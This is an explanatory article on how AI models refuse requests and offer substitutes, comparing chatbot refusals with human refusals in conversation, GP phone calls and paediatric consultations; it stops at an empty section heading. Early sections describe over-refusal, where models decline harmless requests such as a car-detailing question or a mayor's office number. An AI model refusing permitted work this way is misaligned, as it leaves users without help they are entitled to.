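# Declining a request and offering a substitute: how users receive it from AI models

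## What it means to decline a request and offer a substitute

A *refusal* is a response in which a large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, does not deliver what the user asked for because it will not or cannot. Often the model then offers a *substitute*, which is something different in place of what the user requested. Offering a substitute after declining is a *counter-offer*. In a sample exchange that OpenAI (2025) wrote to show how its models should behave, a user asks for the lyrics of a copyrighted song, and the model declines and offers an analysis of the song's themes.

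People often make counter-offers to each other, and linguists studied how people refuse long before chatbots existed. More recently, some researchers have classified the refusals that language models write, and others have asked users how they perceive those refusals. These are separate kinds of evidence. Counting the apologies in model refusals doesn't show how users feel, and people may react differently to a refusal from a colleague than to one from a machine.

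### Why models decline

Most refusals go back to company policy, to a judgement that the response would do harm, or to plain inability.

Whether a model provides song lyrics is a matter of policy. OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells its models to respect copyright, protect people's private information, and withhold detailed instructions for illicit or dangerous acts.

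Whether a request is harmful depends more on the individual case. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They ask the model to weigh the benefits of helping against the possible harm, considering how likely and severe the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether the information is already freely available.

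A model may also decline for the more ordinary reason that it can't answer. *Broadening the scope of noncompliance*, a 2024 post from the research institute Ai2, gives the example of a question about events after the model's training data ends. It also covers requests based on a mistake, such as asking when George Orwell wrote *Tom Sawyer*, where the model should correct the premise.

Researchers often sort refusals into two classes. *Cannot or Should Not* (2024) separates refusals where the model cannot comply from those where it should not, and *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) makes a similar distinction. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) classify refusals by the reason given in the response, which may be inability, policy, ethics or no reason at all. The stated reason may differ from the actual cause. A model that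 declines because its developer trained it on a company rule can still write that the request is wrong, and the user sees only that explanation.

Models also sometimes decline harmless requests, often because the requests look like harmful ones. This is called *over-refusal*. Ai2 gives the example "How to break into the car detailing business?", which a model might mistake for a question about breaking into cars. Very similar requests can call for different responses. OpenAI wants a model to give out the office phone number of Toronto's mayor, and counts a refusal on privacy grounds as a violation. If the user then asks for the mayor's personal number, the model should decline, and it may offer the office contact details as a substitute.

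### One request, five replies

In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) give written guidelines to a model that sorts other models' responses into refusals and genuine answers. In one example from the guidelines, a user who missed work wants help writing "a convincing lie" for the boss. The sample reply declines to create false information, then offers help with an honest explanation or with raising flexible working with the supervisor. The exchange is an illustration and does not record what any particular model wrote.

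The same request could get at least five kinds of reply. The wordings below are also illustrations, and the first four begin the same way to make the differences easier to see.

| Form | Reply to the user who wants the lie |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't help with that, because the story would mislead your employer." |
| Redirection with an offered substitute | "I can't help with that, but I can help you write an honest explanation instead." |
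| Redirection with a delivered substitute | "I can't help with that, but here is an honest message you could send: 'I'm sorry I wasn't in yesterday. Something personal came up and I should have told you sooner. I'll catch up today.'" |
| Partial compliance | "Excuses for a missed day are usually short and ordinary, like an illness or a family matter. It helps to contact your boss early and to say when you'll catch up." |

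A *direct refusal* contains neither a reason nor a substitute. *Redirection* is an open refusal followed by related, permitted help or an offer of it. An *offered substitute* is a proposal that the user has to accept before getting any help. A *delivered substitute* is included in the response itself. Li and colleagues count a response as delivering an alternative only if it carries the alternative out. Their category of mere offers is wide, covering both a specific proposal like the one in the table and the stock line inviting the user to ask about something else, which is barely a counter-offer.

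A model that writes a substitute without first offering to has to guess at details. The draft message in the table assumes that something personal came up and that the user gave no warning, but neither fact is in the request. If the guess is wrong, the substitute also contains a lie, though a smaller one than the user requested.

*Partial compliance* gives part of what the user asked for, or general information about it, and withholds the rest. Researchers disagree about where it begins. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, use the term for a response that looks cooperative, stays vague on purpose and never states a refusal. The last reply in the table fits that description. Li and colleagues require the response to contain a recognisable part of what the user requested, however useful the rest is. By that rule the last reply is probably a plain refusal, since it discusses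 excuses in general and does not write one for this user. A message to the boss that was complete except for the excuse would come closer to partial compliance.

A model can also comply partially and be open about what it leaves out. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people. The model writes the advertisement without the exclusion and tells the user that it left it out and why.

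Whether a model should decline to write the lie at all is open to dispute. Askell and colleagues hold Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people's, but that standard covers only what Claude itself asserts. Whether Claude may help someone else deceive a third party depends on the harm. A lie about one day off usually does little damage, and the user could invent one in a minute without help. But the employer has some claim not to be deceived, and a false story about an illness could grow into something worse. A user who thinks the lie is trivial may well see every reply in the table as over-refusal, and will judge the rest of the wording accordingly.

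### What the user may be reacting to

A user who asks for a lie and is offered an honest explanation instead might be annoyed because they didn't get the lie, because of what the reply implies about someone who asks for one, or because an honest explanation is no use to them. Each cause would need a different remedy.

None of the five replies gives the user the lie. Politeness doesn't change that, and how much it matters depends on how badly the user needed the lie and how easily they can get it elsewhere. A direct refusal at least wastes no time. Askell and colleagues want Claude to tell users what it cannot help with, even when it doesn't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. The partial compliance in the table can waste time, because the user may spend another two messages asking for a story the model won't write.

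The wording's implications about the user affect the user's *face*, sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person claims in front of others. Li and colleagues use a later refinement by the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who separate the wish to be valued (positive face) from the wish to act without interference (negative face). A refusal can damage both by rejecting what the user hoped for and blocking what the user was trying to do.

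Much then depends on the *account*, the reason a speaker gives for not doing what the other person asked. Li and colleagues explain that different accounts put the blame in different places. When asked for a false excuse for the missed day of work, a model could blame itself ("I don't know enough about your job to write something believable"), the company ("My guidelines don't allow it") or the user ("It would be wrong to deceive your employer"). All three leave the user without a lie, but only the last judges the user for wanting one. The reason in the table, that the story would mislead the employer, describes a consequence without quite condemning anyone, though many people would still hear it as condemnation.

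A reply can imply something about the user without giving a reason for declining. The offer of "an honest explanation" implies that the original plan was dishonest. Although the user said "lie" first, answering with "honest" is still a correction of sorts. A reply is *moralising* when it presents the request, or the person who made it, as morally wrong. It is *patronising* when it treats the user, without grounds, as someone whose needs, state or abilities the model knows better than they do. "It sounds as if you're struggling to cope at work" would be patronising here, since the user mentioned only a missed day.

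A counter-offer may partly make up for a refusal, but it also imposes on the user. Li and colleagues note that suggestions and offers put pressure on the hearer's negative face, the desire to act without interference, because they steer the hearer towards a course the hearer did not choose. A user who came with a plan must then accept the model's alternative or turn it down.

A substitute's value depends on why the user made the request. Askell and colleagues separate a user's immediate desires, the specific outcomes they want from the exchange, from their final goals, the deeper purpose behind the request. Here the immediate desire is for a lie, and the final goal might be to stay out of trouble or to keep a private matter private. If the user overslept and has a forgiving boss, an honest explanation may work as well as the lie, perhaps better. If the user spent the day at an interview with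 a competitor, they cannot send an honest explanation, but the short message in the table might still serve them because it apologises and reveals almost nothing. Two substitutes that both count as "honest" can therefore differ greatly in value, and the model often lacks the facts to tell whether it is offering the more useful one.

These reactions are hard to separate by comparing whole replies. The offered substitute in the table differs from the direct refusal both in proposing help and in using the word "honest". If users preferred one reply, researchers couldn't tell from that alone which difference caused the preference, or whether one had partly cancelled the other. A cleaner comparison would keep the help constant and change only the wording, for example by comparing "I can help you write an honest explanation instead" with "I can help you write a short note that doesn't go into why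 you were away". The second offer involves no lie and no comment on the user's first plan. The opposite test would keep the wording fixed and vary how useful the draft was.

### Ratings, choices and behaviour

Researchers have three main ways to find out how users receive a response, and the same response can do well on one and badly on another.

Zheng and colleagues had participants complete a survey straight after each exchange, giving *ratings*, or numbers on a seven-point scale. They rated, among other things, how helpful and appropriate the response was, how satisfied it left them, and how frustrated or disturbed they felt. Separate scales are useful because the user who wanted the lie might find a refusal entirely appropriate and still be frustrated by it. However, the researchers supplied the requests and motives, and participants read responses prepared in advance. Someone who imagines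 having missed work has less at stake than someone whose boss is waiting for an answer. One scale measured willingness to use the model again, which is a stated intention and doesn't show whether the person comes back.

For a *choice*, the researcher shows a person two or more replies to the same request side by side and asks which they prefer. This avoids the problem of participants using rating scales differently. But a choice shows only relative preference, so a participant might pick the drafted message over the direct refusal while thinking both useless. Seeing the replies together also changes the task, since a real user gets one reply without another to compare it with. Outside research, developers use choices to train *reward models*, which score responses to guide the training of other models.

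*Behaviour* is what the user does next. The user might accept the offer of an honest explanation, reword the request, argue, try another model, or close the window. Measuring behaviour doesn't require users to remember or predict their feelings, and data from ordinary use comes from people with real requests. But behaviour is easy to misread. A user who leaves after receiving the drafted message may have copied it gratefully or given up in disgust, and the log looks the same. A user who accepts the draft may then replace "something personal came up" with an invented trip to hospital. Comparing replies in ordinary use is also difficult because users don't receive them at random. If direct refusals mostly follow the worst requests, the people who receive them will differ from those who receive counter-offers, and their next steps may differ regardless of the wording.

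None of the three measures shows whether the model was right to decline. The user who wanted a lie might give the highest rating to a reply that supplied a good one, and the employer is not surveyed.

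## How people say no to requests in conversation

People can agree to a request in a word, but when they refuse, they usually hesitate, say something appreciative, give a reason, and quite often leave out the word "no". Most of what researchers know about this comes from *conversation analysis*, the turn-by-turn study of recorded talk to learn how people do things such as request and refuse. Harvey Sacks began the field with lectures at UCLA in 1964. According to Heritage's *Conversation Analysis*, Sacks wanted anyone to be able to check an analysis against the recording, and he expected close study to reveal things that nobody would think to invent.

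### What "preferred" means

Conversation analysts call accepting a request the *preferred* response and refusing it the *dispreferred* one. A dispreferred response is one that speakers typically delay, soften and explain. The terms have nothing to do with what anyone wants. Schegloff, in *On an Actual Virtual Servo-Mechanism for Guessing Bad News*, points out that people can decline an invitation in this reluctant style while privately delighted to have an excuse.

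Sacks introduced the idea in a 1973 lecture, and others worked it out in detail. In her main chapter on it, published in 1984, Anita Pomerantz compared how people agree and disagree with each other's opinions. Disagreement tended to come late and hedged, except after self-criticism. If a friend says "I'm hopeless at this", agreeing is awkward, and people disagree promptly. In a book from the same year, Heritage argued that these habits favour actions that keep people on good terms and limit those that set them at odds.

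The same concern affects what people do before they ask. Schegloff (2012), in *The organization of preference/dispreference*, treats rejection as the most common problem that preliminary questions seem designed to avoid. In a call that Heritage reproduces, John asks Judy what she is doing, and she says that she and someone else are going out. John says he was about to invite her over but can't very well do so now, and the subject is settled without Judy having to refuse him.

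The preferred response can depend on the request. Schegloff gives the example of a second helping of dessert, where the host may expect a polite "no" the first time, and suggests that such expectations may differ between cultures.

### One refusal, line by line

The psychologists Kitzinger and Frith (1999), in *Just say no?*, list four things that refusals routinely contain. There is a delay, then a preface such as "well" or "uh", then a *palliative*, which is anything that eases the blow (thanks, an apology, a compliment), and then an account, or reason. Not every refusal has all four. Schegloff prints a telephone call that manages with two, and it goes like this, with the spelling tidied:

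1. Vicky says she has called to see if Karen wants to "come over and watch the Classics Theater".
2. Neither speaks for 0.3 seconds. Karen could accept here, and doesn't.
3. Vicky adds "Sandy and Tom and I". The invitation was already complete, so the addition gives Karen a second chance to respond, and perhaps another reason to come.
4. Karen asks, "She Stoops to Conquer?" It's a natural thing to ask, but it also puts off the answer.
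5. After 0.4 seconds Vicky confirms that this is the play. Another 0.3 seconds pass.
6. Karen says, "Mom just asked me to watch it with her."

Karen never explicitly declines. She gives an account, and Vicky has to infer the refusal from it. The account is also considerate, because it shows that Karen is going to watch the same programme, so there is nothing wrong with Vicky's choice, and that Karen's mother happened to ask first. By contrast, in an acceptance that Schegloff sets beside it, the invited person says "I would like to" before the other speaker has quite finished inviting her.

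Many of the classic examples of people saying no involve invitations rather than requests. Conversation analysts usually group the two with offers and proposals, since in all of them one person asks another to commit to something. But someone who turns down an invitation mostly forgoes something themselves, while turning down a request leaves another person without help, so declined invitations are only a loose parallel to a chatbot's refusals.

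### How long people wait

For decades, the claim that refusals come after a delay rested mainly on single cases and small collections. Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, tested it on 185 telephone calls. They searched the calls for every request, offer, invitation, proposal and suggestion, and kept the 195 where they could measure the gap before the response. They counted the 123 responses that contained any acceptance as preferred, and the other 72, the rejections, as dispreferred.

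The most common gap before the first word of a reply was about 250 milliseconds for both acceptances and rejections, contrary to what textbooks had suggested. Rejections tended to become audible slightly sooner, because speakers often breathe in before refusing, and the breath can overlap the end of the other person's turn.

"Well" opened 29% of rejections and only 5% of acceptances, and 78% of responses that began with it were rejections. Kendrick and Torreira measured how long people took to reach the first word of the answer itself, after any breath, "well" or "um". That word most often came at about 600 milliseconds in rejections and about 300 in acceptances. In a quarter of rejections it had still not come after 700 milliseconds, compared with 9% of acceptances.

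Kendrick and Torreira then sorted responses into four types, based on whether speakers accept or refuse and how they deliver the answer. They treated the two separately because people can accept grudgingly or refuse flatly.

| Type of response | Example | Number | Most common start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain acceptance | "What a good idea." | 87 | 275 ms after the request or offer |
| Qualified acceptance | "Yes, as far as I know?" | 36 | 500 ms after |
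| Ordinary rejection, softened or implied | "Um, no, I don't think so." | 54 | 325 ms after |
| Flat rejection | "Oh no" | 18 | 50 ms before the other speaker finished |

Response time was more closely related to how people phrased their answer than to whether they said yes or no. Hedged acceptances usually came later than ordinary rejections, and flat rejections came earliest. Based on the percentages, about 29 responses started after 700 milliseconds. Of those, 18 were rejections and 11 were acceptances, 9 of which were hedged. So a long pause was a good sign that the speaker was about to hedge, but a much weaker sign that the answer was no.

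A quarter of the rejections were flat, more than the usual description of refusals would suggest, and not all of these were rude. In one call, Leslie offers Joy some frozen fruit in return for a favour, and Joy exclaims "for goodness sake" and says she doesn't want anything. A hesitant refusal might have implied that she had thought about payment.

The sample probably understates how drawn out a refusal can get. To avoid gaps that were hard to measure, Kendrick and Torreira left out exchanges in which the first speaker added something after a pause or other talk came between the request and the response, both of which happen in Vicky and Karen's call.

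Listeners seem to notice long gaps before a reply. Kendrick and Torreira describe an experiment in which Felicia Roberts and Alexander Francis played people scripted requests, each followed by an acceptance, and varied the silence between request and acceptance from 200 to 1,200 milliseconds. Ratings of the second speaker's willingness did not change reliably up to 700 milliseconds, but dropped between 700 and 800.

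Delays that suggest a refusal are much longer in writing than in speech. Rendle-Short (2015), in *Dispreferred responses when texting*, studied 329 text-message exchanges and found that a response to a request or invitation was much more likely to be "no" than "yes" if it took more than a minute. People presumably judge a delay against what is normal for the medium and for the other person.

A silence can also come before a yes. *When delayed responses are productive* (2020) draws on recordings of mediators and salespeople, and of emergency call-takers and police negotiators talking to people in suicidal crisis. When someone had already resisted, a delay could lead to agreement. The pause separated the new answer from the earlier resistance, so the person could give way and still save some face.

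### Reasons and who they blame

In one of Heritage's examples, Edgerton offers to do the shopping for a family dealing with an injury. Michael waits 0.7 seconds and begins, "Well that's most kind Edgerton". Without the "well", Edgerton could have taken this as a yes. Michael then says "at the moment no" and explains that there are still two boys at home. Edgerton presumably didn't know about the boys, so he couldn't have known that the family didn't need his help. According to Heritage, this reason deflects any suggestion that something was wrong with Edgerton or the offer.

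Kitzinger and Frith note that people commonly refuse by saying they are unable to do something rather than that they don't want to, which gives the reason a "no blame" quality. Saying "I can't" attributes the refusal to circumstances, while "you shouldn't" implies that the problem lies with the request, and so with the person who made it.

CARLA's *Refusals*, a page from a language-teaching research centre at the University of Minnesota, reproduces a list of refusal strategies by Leslie Beebe, Tomoko Takahashi and Robin Uliss-Weltz (1990). The list includes excuses ("I have a headache"), statements of principle ("I never do business with friends") and criticism of the request ("That's a terrible idea!"). An excuse implies that the request was reasonable but came at a bad time. A statement of principle is nominally about the speaker but implies that the requester would have done better not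 to ask, and criticism makes that blame explicit.

Suppose the employee who missed a day of work asks a colleague, instead of a chatbot, to help make up a story for the boss. The colleague could say "I've got to run", "I stay out of that sort of thing" or "You shouldn't lie to your boss". With the first reply, the colleague avoids judging the employee, but the reply may not be true, and the employee can ask again later.

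Blameless reasons for refusing are often both untrue and temporary. Kitzinger and Frith held focus groups with 58 female school and university students about refusing sex. The participants recommended headaches, tiredness and menstruation as excuses that a young man would accept, whether or not they were true. They also talked at length about the trouble with saying "not yet", which postpones the problem. A reason based on circumstances stops working once they change, and a determined requester can sometimes change them. Saying "you shouldn't" is harder on the requester but leaves less to bargain over.

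### Two ways of studying refusals

Beebe and colleagues worked in politeness research rather than conversation analysis. Brown and Levinson's account of face, which shaped that research, starts from what people have to lose. It predicts that speakers need to soften what they say more as the imposition, the social distance and the other person's power increase. To find out how learners of English carry over habits from their first language, Beebe and colleagues gave people written situations and asked them to fill in what they would say.

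A questionnaire gives everyone the same situation, which recordings never do, but respondents don't have to sit through a silence or deal with a requester who tries again. Heritage reports that Sacks generally opposed coding, experiments and role play because they presuppose what the researcher will find, and that he thought invented examples were limited to what an audience would find reasonable. Researchers in the field have since become less strict, and Kendrick and Torreira's study depends on coding.

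Recordings preserve what the refused person said next, which is good evidence of how that person took the refusal, but conversation analysts do not claim to infer feelings from a transcript. We cannot tell from Vicky's call whether she was disappointed or liked Karen any less.

### Refusing as a negotiation

The person who asked can often tell that a refusal is coming and change the request first. Judy Davidson studied these revisions, which she called *subsequent versions*, in a 1984 chapter that Kitzinger and Frith draw on heavily. In one of Davidson's recordings, a host tells two guests that they can stay, gets no response for 0.4 seconds, and adds that there is plenty of room. The guests hadn't mentioned room, but the host guessed that it might be an obstacle and addressed it.

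A revision can also make refusing easier. Kitzinger and Frith give an example in which a speaker suggests that someone come over "on the way" and, after a very short pause, asks, "Or doesn't that give you enough time?" The other person can now refuse just by agreeing with the reason offered. In another example, a caller asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, waits two seconds, and then supplies the refusal too by saying "Probably not".

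A weak yes can have the same effect. One of Davidson's speakers asks somebody to make a phone call that night and gets a "yeah". Apparently unconvinced, the speaker waits a moment and says "Please".

Kitzinger and Frith class offering an alternative as a palliative, something that softens a refusal, along with thanks and compliments. Their example is someone who can't come round but invites the other person over instead. Beebe and colleagues treat it as a separate refusal strategy, which includes both "I can do X instead of Y" and "Why don't you ask someone else?" Kendrick and Torreira count it as a rejection, as when Mark proposes that Joanne call him on Saturday morning and she replies that she will probably call on Thursday. These descriptions are compatible, because a counter-offer can soften a refusal and also be how the requester learns that the answer is no.

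A counter-offer also gives the requester something to respond to, and the response may be lukewarm. In another of Kendrick and Torreira's calls, Margy asks Emma to come and help with some bookkeeping. Emma isn't available, and offers to come down after she has had some lunch. After more than a second, Margy says "Well", pauses again, and says "Okay" in a low, flat voice. Emma doesn't treat the matter as settled, and asks whether Margy has to have it done now. Kendrick and Torreira classify Margy's answer as a qualified acceptance, so a tally of accepted counter-offers would count it as a success, even though Emma could hear Margy's lack of enthusiasm.

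In *A delicate balance*, Reichl and Kapogianni separate conflict over positions, which any refusal involves, from conflict between the people. They looked at 17 recorded exchanges, mostly between friends and relatives, in which someone refused something and someone was ironic about it. Ten showed no sign of personal conflict, and in four of the other seven the speakers resolved it. Because Reichl and Kapogianni chose exchanges that contained irony, the proportions are weak evidence about refusals in general, but they do show that people can disagree over positions without personal conflict. They also repeat an observation from earlier work on arguments, that compromise is the only fair way to settle one and that giving in only postpones it. Margy's "Okay" sounds more like giving in than compromising.

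### Whether a refusal has to be blunt to be clear

Kitzinger and Frith argue that indirect refusals are already clear, though many training courses have assumed that they invite misunderstanding. Kitzinger and Frith criticised date rape prevention programmes that taught young women to "just say no", firmly and without giving reasons. They argue that this advice is odd because hardly anyone refuses anything that way.

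Kitzinger and Frith draw their evidence from how people respond to refusals. In one example, a speaker offers to show another some things on a computer, and then to teach them some programming too. The other says, "Well I don't know if I'd wanna get all that involved", and the first answers that it's really interesting. Nobody has said "no", but the first speaker would have no reason to start persuading without having understood a refusal. Kitzinger and Frith also cite Anthony Wootton's 1981 study of more than 100 requests by four-year-olds in Aberdeen. The parents could simply have said "no", but they often avoided the word and generally used the same delays, softening and reasons.

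They conclude from this that a man who says he didn't understand an indirect refusal is claiming an implausible ignorance of ordinary conversation. They think the problem is that some men dislike the refusal. They also worry that insisting on an explicit "no" makes every other form of refusal look doubtful, which helps men who want to claim confusion.

Kitzinger and Frith partly acknowledge a weak point in the argument. They knew of no research on recordings of people actually refusing sex, so their examples come from phone calls and homes, and their focus groups only talked about refusing. They also say that a pause of a fifth of a second is often enough to imply a refusal. Kendrick and Torreira later found that acceptances commonly follow a gap of that length too, which makes it doubtful that the pause alone implies a refusal. But the main argument doesn't depend on that figure, because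 people interpret the pause together with the "well", the compliment and the excuse, and they usually recognize the refusal correctly.

People can also understand a refusal without accepting it as final. The speaker with the computer understood the refusal and kept going. A blunt refusal may discourage another attempt, but people often hear an immediate "no" without a reason as rude or hostile.

### What a text-only machine could borrow

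None of these studies involved a machine, so anything they suggest about chatbots is inference. The findings on wording and order should carry over best, because a language model can also thank the user, give a reason and make a counter-offer, before or after the refusal. The findings on blame probably carry over too, since "You shouldn't lie to your boss" criticizes the user whether a person or a model writes it. "I can't" is less straightforward because a model has no prior commitments. If the real obstacle is a company rule, a vague "can't" can be dishonest, as the polite human excuse sometimes is.

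Hinting at a refusal is riskier for a model than it was for Karen, because Vicky could hear the pauses, knew Karen, and could ask at once if she was unsure. A user who gets only a reason and a suggestion might conclude that the model misread the request. Saying openly that it won't do the task takes a few words, and the model can still soften the refusal.

A chatbot mostly can't signal reluctance by hesitating. How long it takes to begin depends on things like server load, the length of the request and whether the model works through a problem before answering, so users have little reason to read a slow reply as reluctance. A model can write "Hmm", but that takes no longer than writing any other word. The user also loses the chance to revise the request during a pause, as Vicky did by adding Sandy and Tom. By the time the user learns that the model is refusing, the reason and the counter-offer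 are usually on the screen too, and the model has chosen the alternative without seeing a revised request.

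## Alternatives offered after a refusal at service desks and in clinics

Receptionists and doctors regularly turn down requests from strangers, often because of rules or shortages they didn't create, so they are a closer comparison for a chatbot than a friend who declines an invitation. Researchers can also compare the alternatives that staff offer with recorded outcomes, such as patient satisfaction scores and prescriptions.

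### Calls to three GP surgeries

A study led by Elizabeth Stokoe, a conversation analyst at Loughborough University, includes calls from two people to different British GP surgeries (family doctors' offices). Each caller learned that the day they wanted was full. One receptionist quickly offered to look for another date. The other confirmed that "we're fully booked this Friday" and let the call end. The medical defence organisation MDDUS summarised the study in *Helpful receptionists can boost patient satisfaction* (2016).

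The team taped 2,780 incoming calls to three English surgeries in October 2014, with permission from the National Health Service, and analysed 447 of them. Patients and staff knew that calls were routinely monitored but didn't know about the study, so they had no reason to behave differently for the researchers.

The researchers first examined calls in detail to find where callers struggled to get what they had rung for. They then turned these observations into questions with fixed answers and used them to code the calls. They recorded whether the receptionist offered an alternative or suggested a future action after not granting a request, who moved the request forward after the receptionist's first response, and whether the receptionist restated the arrangements before the call ended.

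Sikveland, Stokoe and Symonds (2016), in *Patient burden during appointment-making telephone calls to GP practices*, define their main measure, patient burden, by the trouble that patients display in pursuing service. They found it after the receptionist had rejected the first request, and again after the receptionist had begun to end the call. For example, a caller who is refused a Friday appointment has to think of asking about Monday or hang up without an appointment. Someone waiting for X-ray results has to ask when to ring again, unless the receptionist offers to call back.

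The three surgeries differed in burden and in some of the receptionists' habits:

| What receptionists did | Surgery with least burden | Middle surgery | Surgery with most burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered an alternative or a future action after not granting a request | More often | More often | Less often |
| Moved the request forward themselves | More often | Less often | Less often |
| Restated the arrangements at the end | More often | Less often | Less often |

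The difference in offering alternatives was statistically significant (P = 0.007). Receptionists at the middle surgery offered alternatives, as those at the best one did, but their callers still had more work to do. They more often left it to the caller to pursue the request and less often confirmed what would happen next. Alternatives seem to have helped most when the receptionist also followed through on them.

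Loughborough University's *New research sheds light on the real experience of calling the GP* (2016) credits the more effective receptionists with "immediate alternative offers", but the coding gives less support for "immediate". The surgeries differed significantly in whether receptionists offered an alternative at some point after a refusal, but not in whether their first response to the request contained an offer. Callers' reactions to that first response did not differ significantly either, so a caller's "okay" is apparently a poor guide to how much work the caller still has to do.

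The team then compared burden with each surgery's scores in the GP Patient Survey, which is independent of the study. At the surgery with the least burden, 88% of patients were satisfied with their experience of making an appointment, compared with 59% at the surgery with the most.

A comparison of three surgeries can show an association but not a cause. Even a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in six. A surgery short of appointments has fewer alternatives to offer, and its patients would be unhappy however well the receptionists handled the phone. The survey respondents were not necessarily the recorded callers, so the study can't show whether the callers who were offered alternatives were the satisfied ones. A trial that trained receptionists at some surgeries and not at others would be a better test.

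### Handing the work back

"Would you like to do it yourself?", the title of a chapter by Vinkhuyzen and Szymanski (2005) on service requests that staff do not grant, is a counter-offer. A customer who accepts it has to do all the work they had hoped to hand over. Someone who wants a single page copied may well be quicker at the machine than in the queue, but for someone who can't work the machine, the offer amounts to a refusal.

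One useful way to judge an alternative is by how much the customer still has to do after accepting it. If a receptionist offers to look for another date, the caller only has to say yes. "Ring again at eight tomorrow" is just as specific, but the caller has to start over, with no better chance of an appointment than before. In *Loops and hurdles*, a study of interviews with British patients, one person with a urinary infection describes lying awake in pain for half the night and not being up at eight, "so invariably I don't get an appointment". Another patient, who was at one point in a phone queue of nine, gave up and lived with the problem. A surgery that looked only at its call records might not count either case as a refusal.

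Staff can also pass the work to somebody else. *Primary care physician responses to requests by older adults for unnecessary drugs*, a qualitative study, found that doctors mostly declined such requests by explaining the drawbacks and talking the patient out of the drug. Sometimes they rebuffed the patient or referred them to another practitioner. Referral appeared to save the doctor time without annoying the patient, but it could lead to tests and treatments that the patient didn't need. A patient's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the substitute was good, particularly when its downsides appear later and elsewhere.

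People who have been let down before are harder to satisfy, even when someone agrees to help them. *Request-Granting-Resistance Sequence in Chinese Public Service Calls* (Li, 2021) examined 200 calls to a radio helpline on which officials answer citizens' requests for assistance. Callers, or the programme's host on their behalf, sometimes resisted when an official agreed to help. Many had already tried and failed to get the problem solved, and their complaints also demanded an explanation of what had gone wrong, which a new promise doesn't provide.

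### Ruling out antibiotics

A paediatrician treating a child's cold can recommend a treatment ("I'm gonna give her some cough medicine") or rule one out ("She doesn't need any antibiotics"). Antibiotics don't work on viruses, which cause most colds, but in earlier American surveys between 48% and 65% of parents expected a prescription. The doctor may have to refuse something the parent wants but never asks for.

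Stivers (2005), in *Non-antibiotic treatment recommendations*, compared recommendations for a treatment with recommendations against one in 309 filmed visits to American paediatricians. In all of these visits, the doctor recommended something other than antibiotics. Doctors opened with a recommendation for a treatment in 252 visits and against one in 29. In the other 28, they recommended nothing or used wording that fell between the two.

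Parents were less likely to resist when the doctor opened by proposing a specific treatment than when the doctor opened by ruling one out. Stivers counts it as resistance when a parent challenges the recommendation, doubts that it will work or asks about something else. Of the 29 doctors who opened by ruling a treatment out, 24 went on to propose a substitute. But it came after the parent had already had a chance to object, and it didn't offset the effect of ruling a treatment out first.

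In one visit, a doctor rules out antibiotics. The father seems about to agree, but his son objects first and then complains about his symptoms as if nobody had dealt with them. The doctor then claims to have been about to discuss other treatments. Parents bring a child to the doctor for a solution, and ruling out antibiotics doesn't give them one, even if it is correct.

A parent's resistance can also lead a doctor to reverse the refusal. Stivers cites research showing that doctors who meet resistance are more likely to think the parent expects antibiotics, and that doctors who think so are more likely to prescribe them, whether or not the child needs them.

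The 2005 article relies on individual visits and leaves the statistics to other publications. Not every parent resists. In another visit, the doctor says the girl probably needs no medication at all, and the parent says "Okay". Doctors may also have opened with "no antibiotics" mainly when a parent had already hinted at wanting them, and those parents might have resisted any wording.

In *Communication Practices and Antibiotic Use for Acute Respiratory Tract Infections in Children*, Mangione-Smith, Zhou and colleagues (2015) measured what happens when doctors both tell parents that antibiotics won't help and suggest ways to make the child feel better. They recruited 28 clinicians at ten practices around Seattle. Right after each visit, parents reported whether the doctor had given each message and rated the child's care from 0 to 10. The researchers analyzed 794 visits for viral infections,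 comparing each group of parents with those who had heard neither message.

| What the parent reported hearing | Risk of an antibiotic prescription | Chance of a 10 out of 10 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Only things to do for the symptoms | 52% lower | No clear difference |
| Only that antibiotics won't help | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Both | 85% lower | 16% higher |

The happiest parents had received both a refusal with a reason and advice on symptoms. Mangione-Smith and colleagues suggest that this advice may feel to parents rather like a prescription, so that they don't go home empty-handed. The ratings fit this idea only weakly, because the plausible range for the increase runs from 1% to 34%, and symptom advice without the explanation made no clear difference.

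The drop in prescribing is harder to interpret, because the cause could run the other way. A doctor who has decided to prescribe antibiotics is unlikely to tell the parent that they won't help, so part of the 85% drop probably reflects doctors explaining a decision they had already made. The clinicians also prescribed antibiotics in only 42 of the 794 visits. When the researchers checked the surveys against video from some of the visits, they found that parents had reported only 60% of the times a doctor told them that antibiotics wouldn't help.

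Getting antibiotics made no measurable difference to how parents rated the visit. The comparison is weak because it includes only 42 prescriptions, but it suggests that these parents didn't rate doctors higher simply for saying yes.

#### Which should come first

Stivers suggests starting with the treatment and ruling out antibiotics afterwards. *Dialogue Around Respiratory Illness Treatment*, a later training presentation from the US Department of Health and Human Services, recommends the opposite order. It tells doctors to always begin with the negative and end with the positive, joining the two with "on the one hand" and "on the other hand" so that parents have no opening to question the first part. The presentation cites the Seattle study for this, but Mangione-Smith and colleagues had no information on which message came first and described the importance of the order as "not yet clear".

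In both recommendations, the doctor doesn't stop at "antibiotics won't help." The HHS version has the doctor continue without leaving a pause in which a parent would speak. This probably reduces objections, including good ones, such as those from a parent whose older child had a "virus" that turned out to be pneumonia.

A randomised trial, *Let's talk about antibiotics*, has since cast some doubt on how much the wording matters. It compared two interventions and found no significant difference in inappropriate prescribing, which was low in both groups. Parents' ratings were also near-perfect in both groups, so neither intervention had much room to outperform the other. The trial report concludes that the communication principles may need re-examining, or may matter less at practices where prescribing has already improved.

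### Saying no to antidepressants

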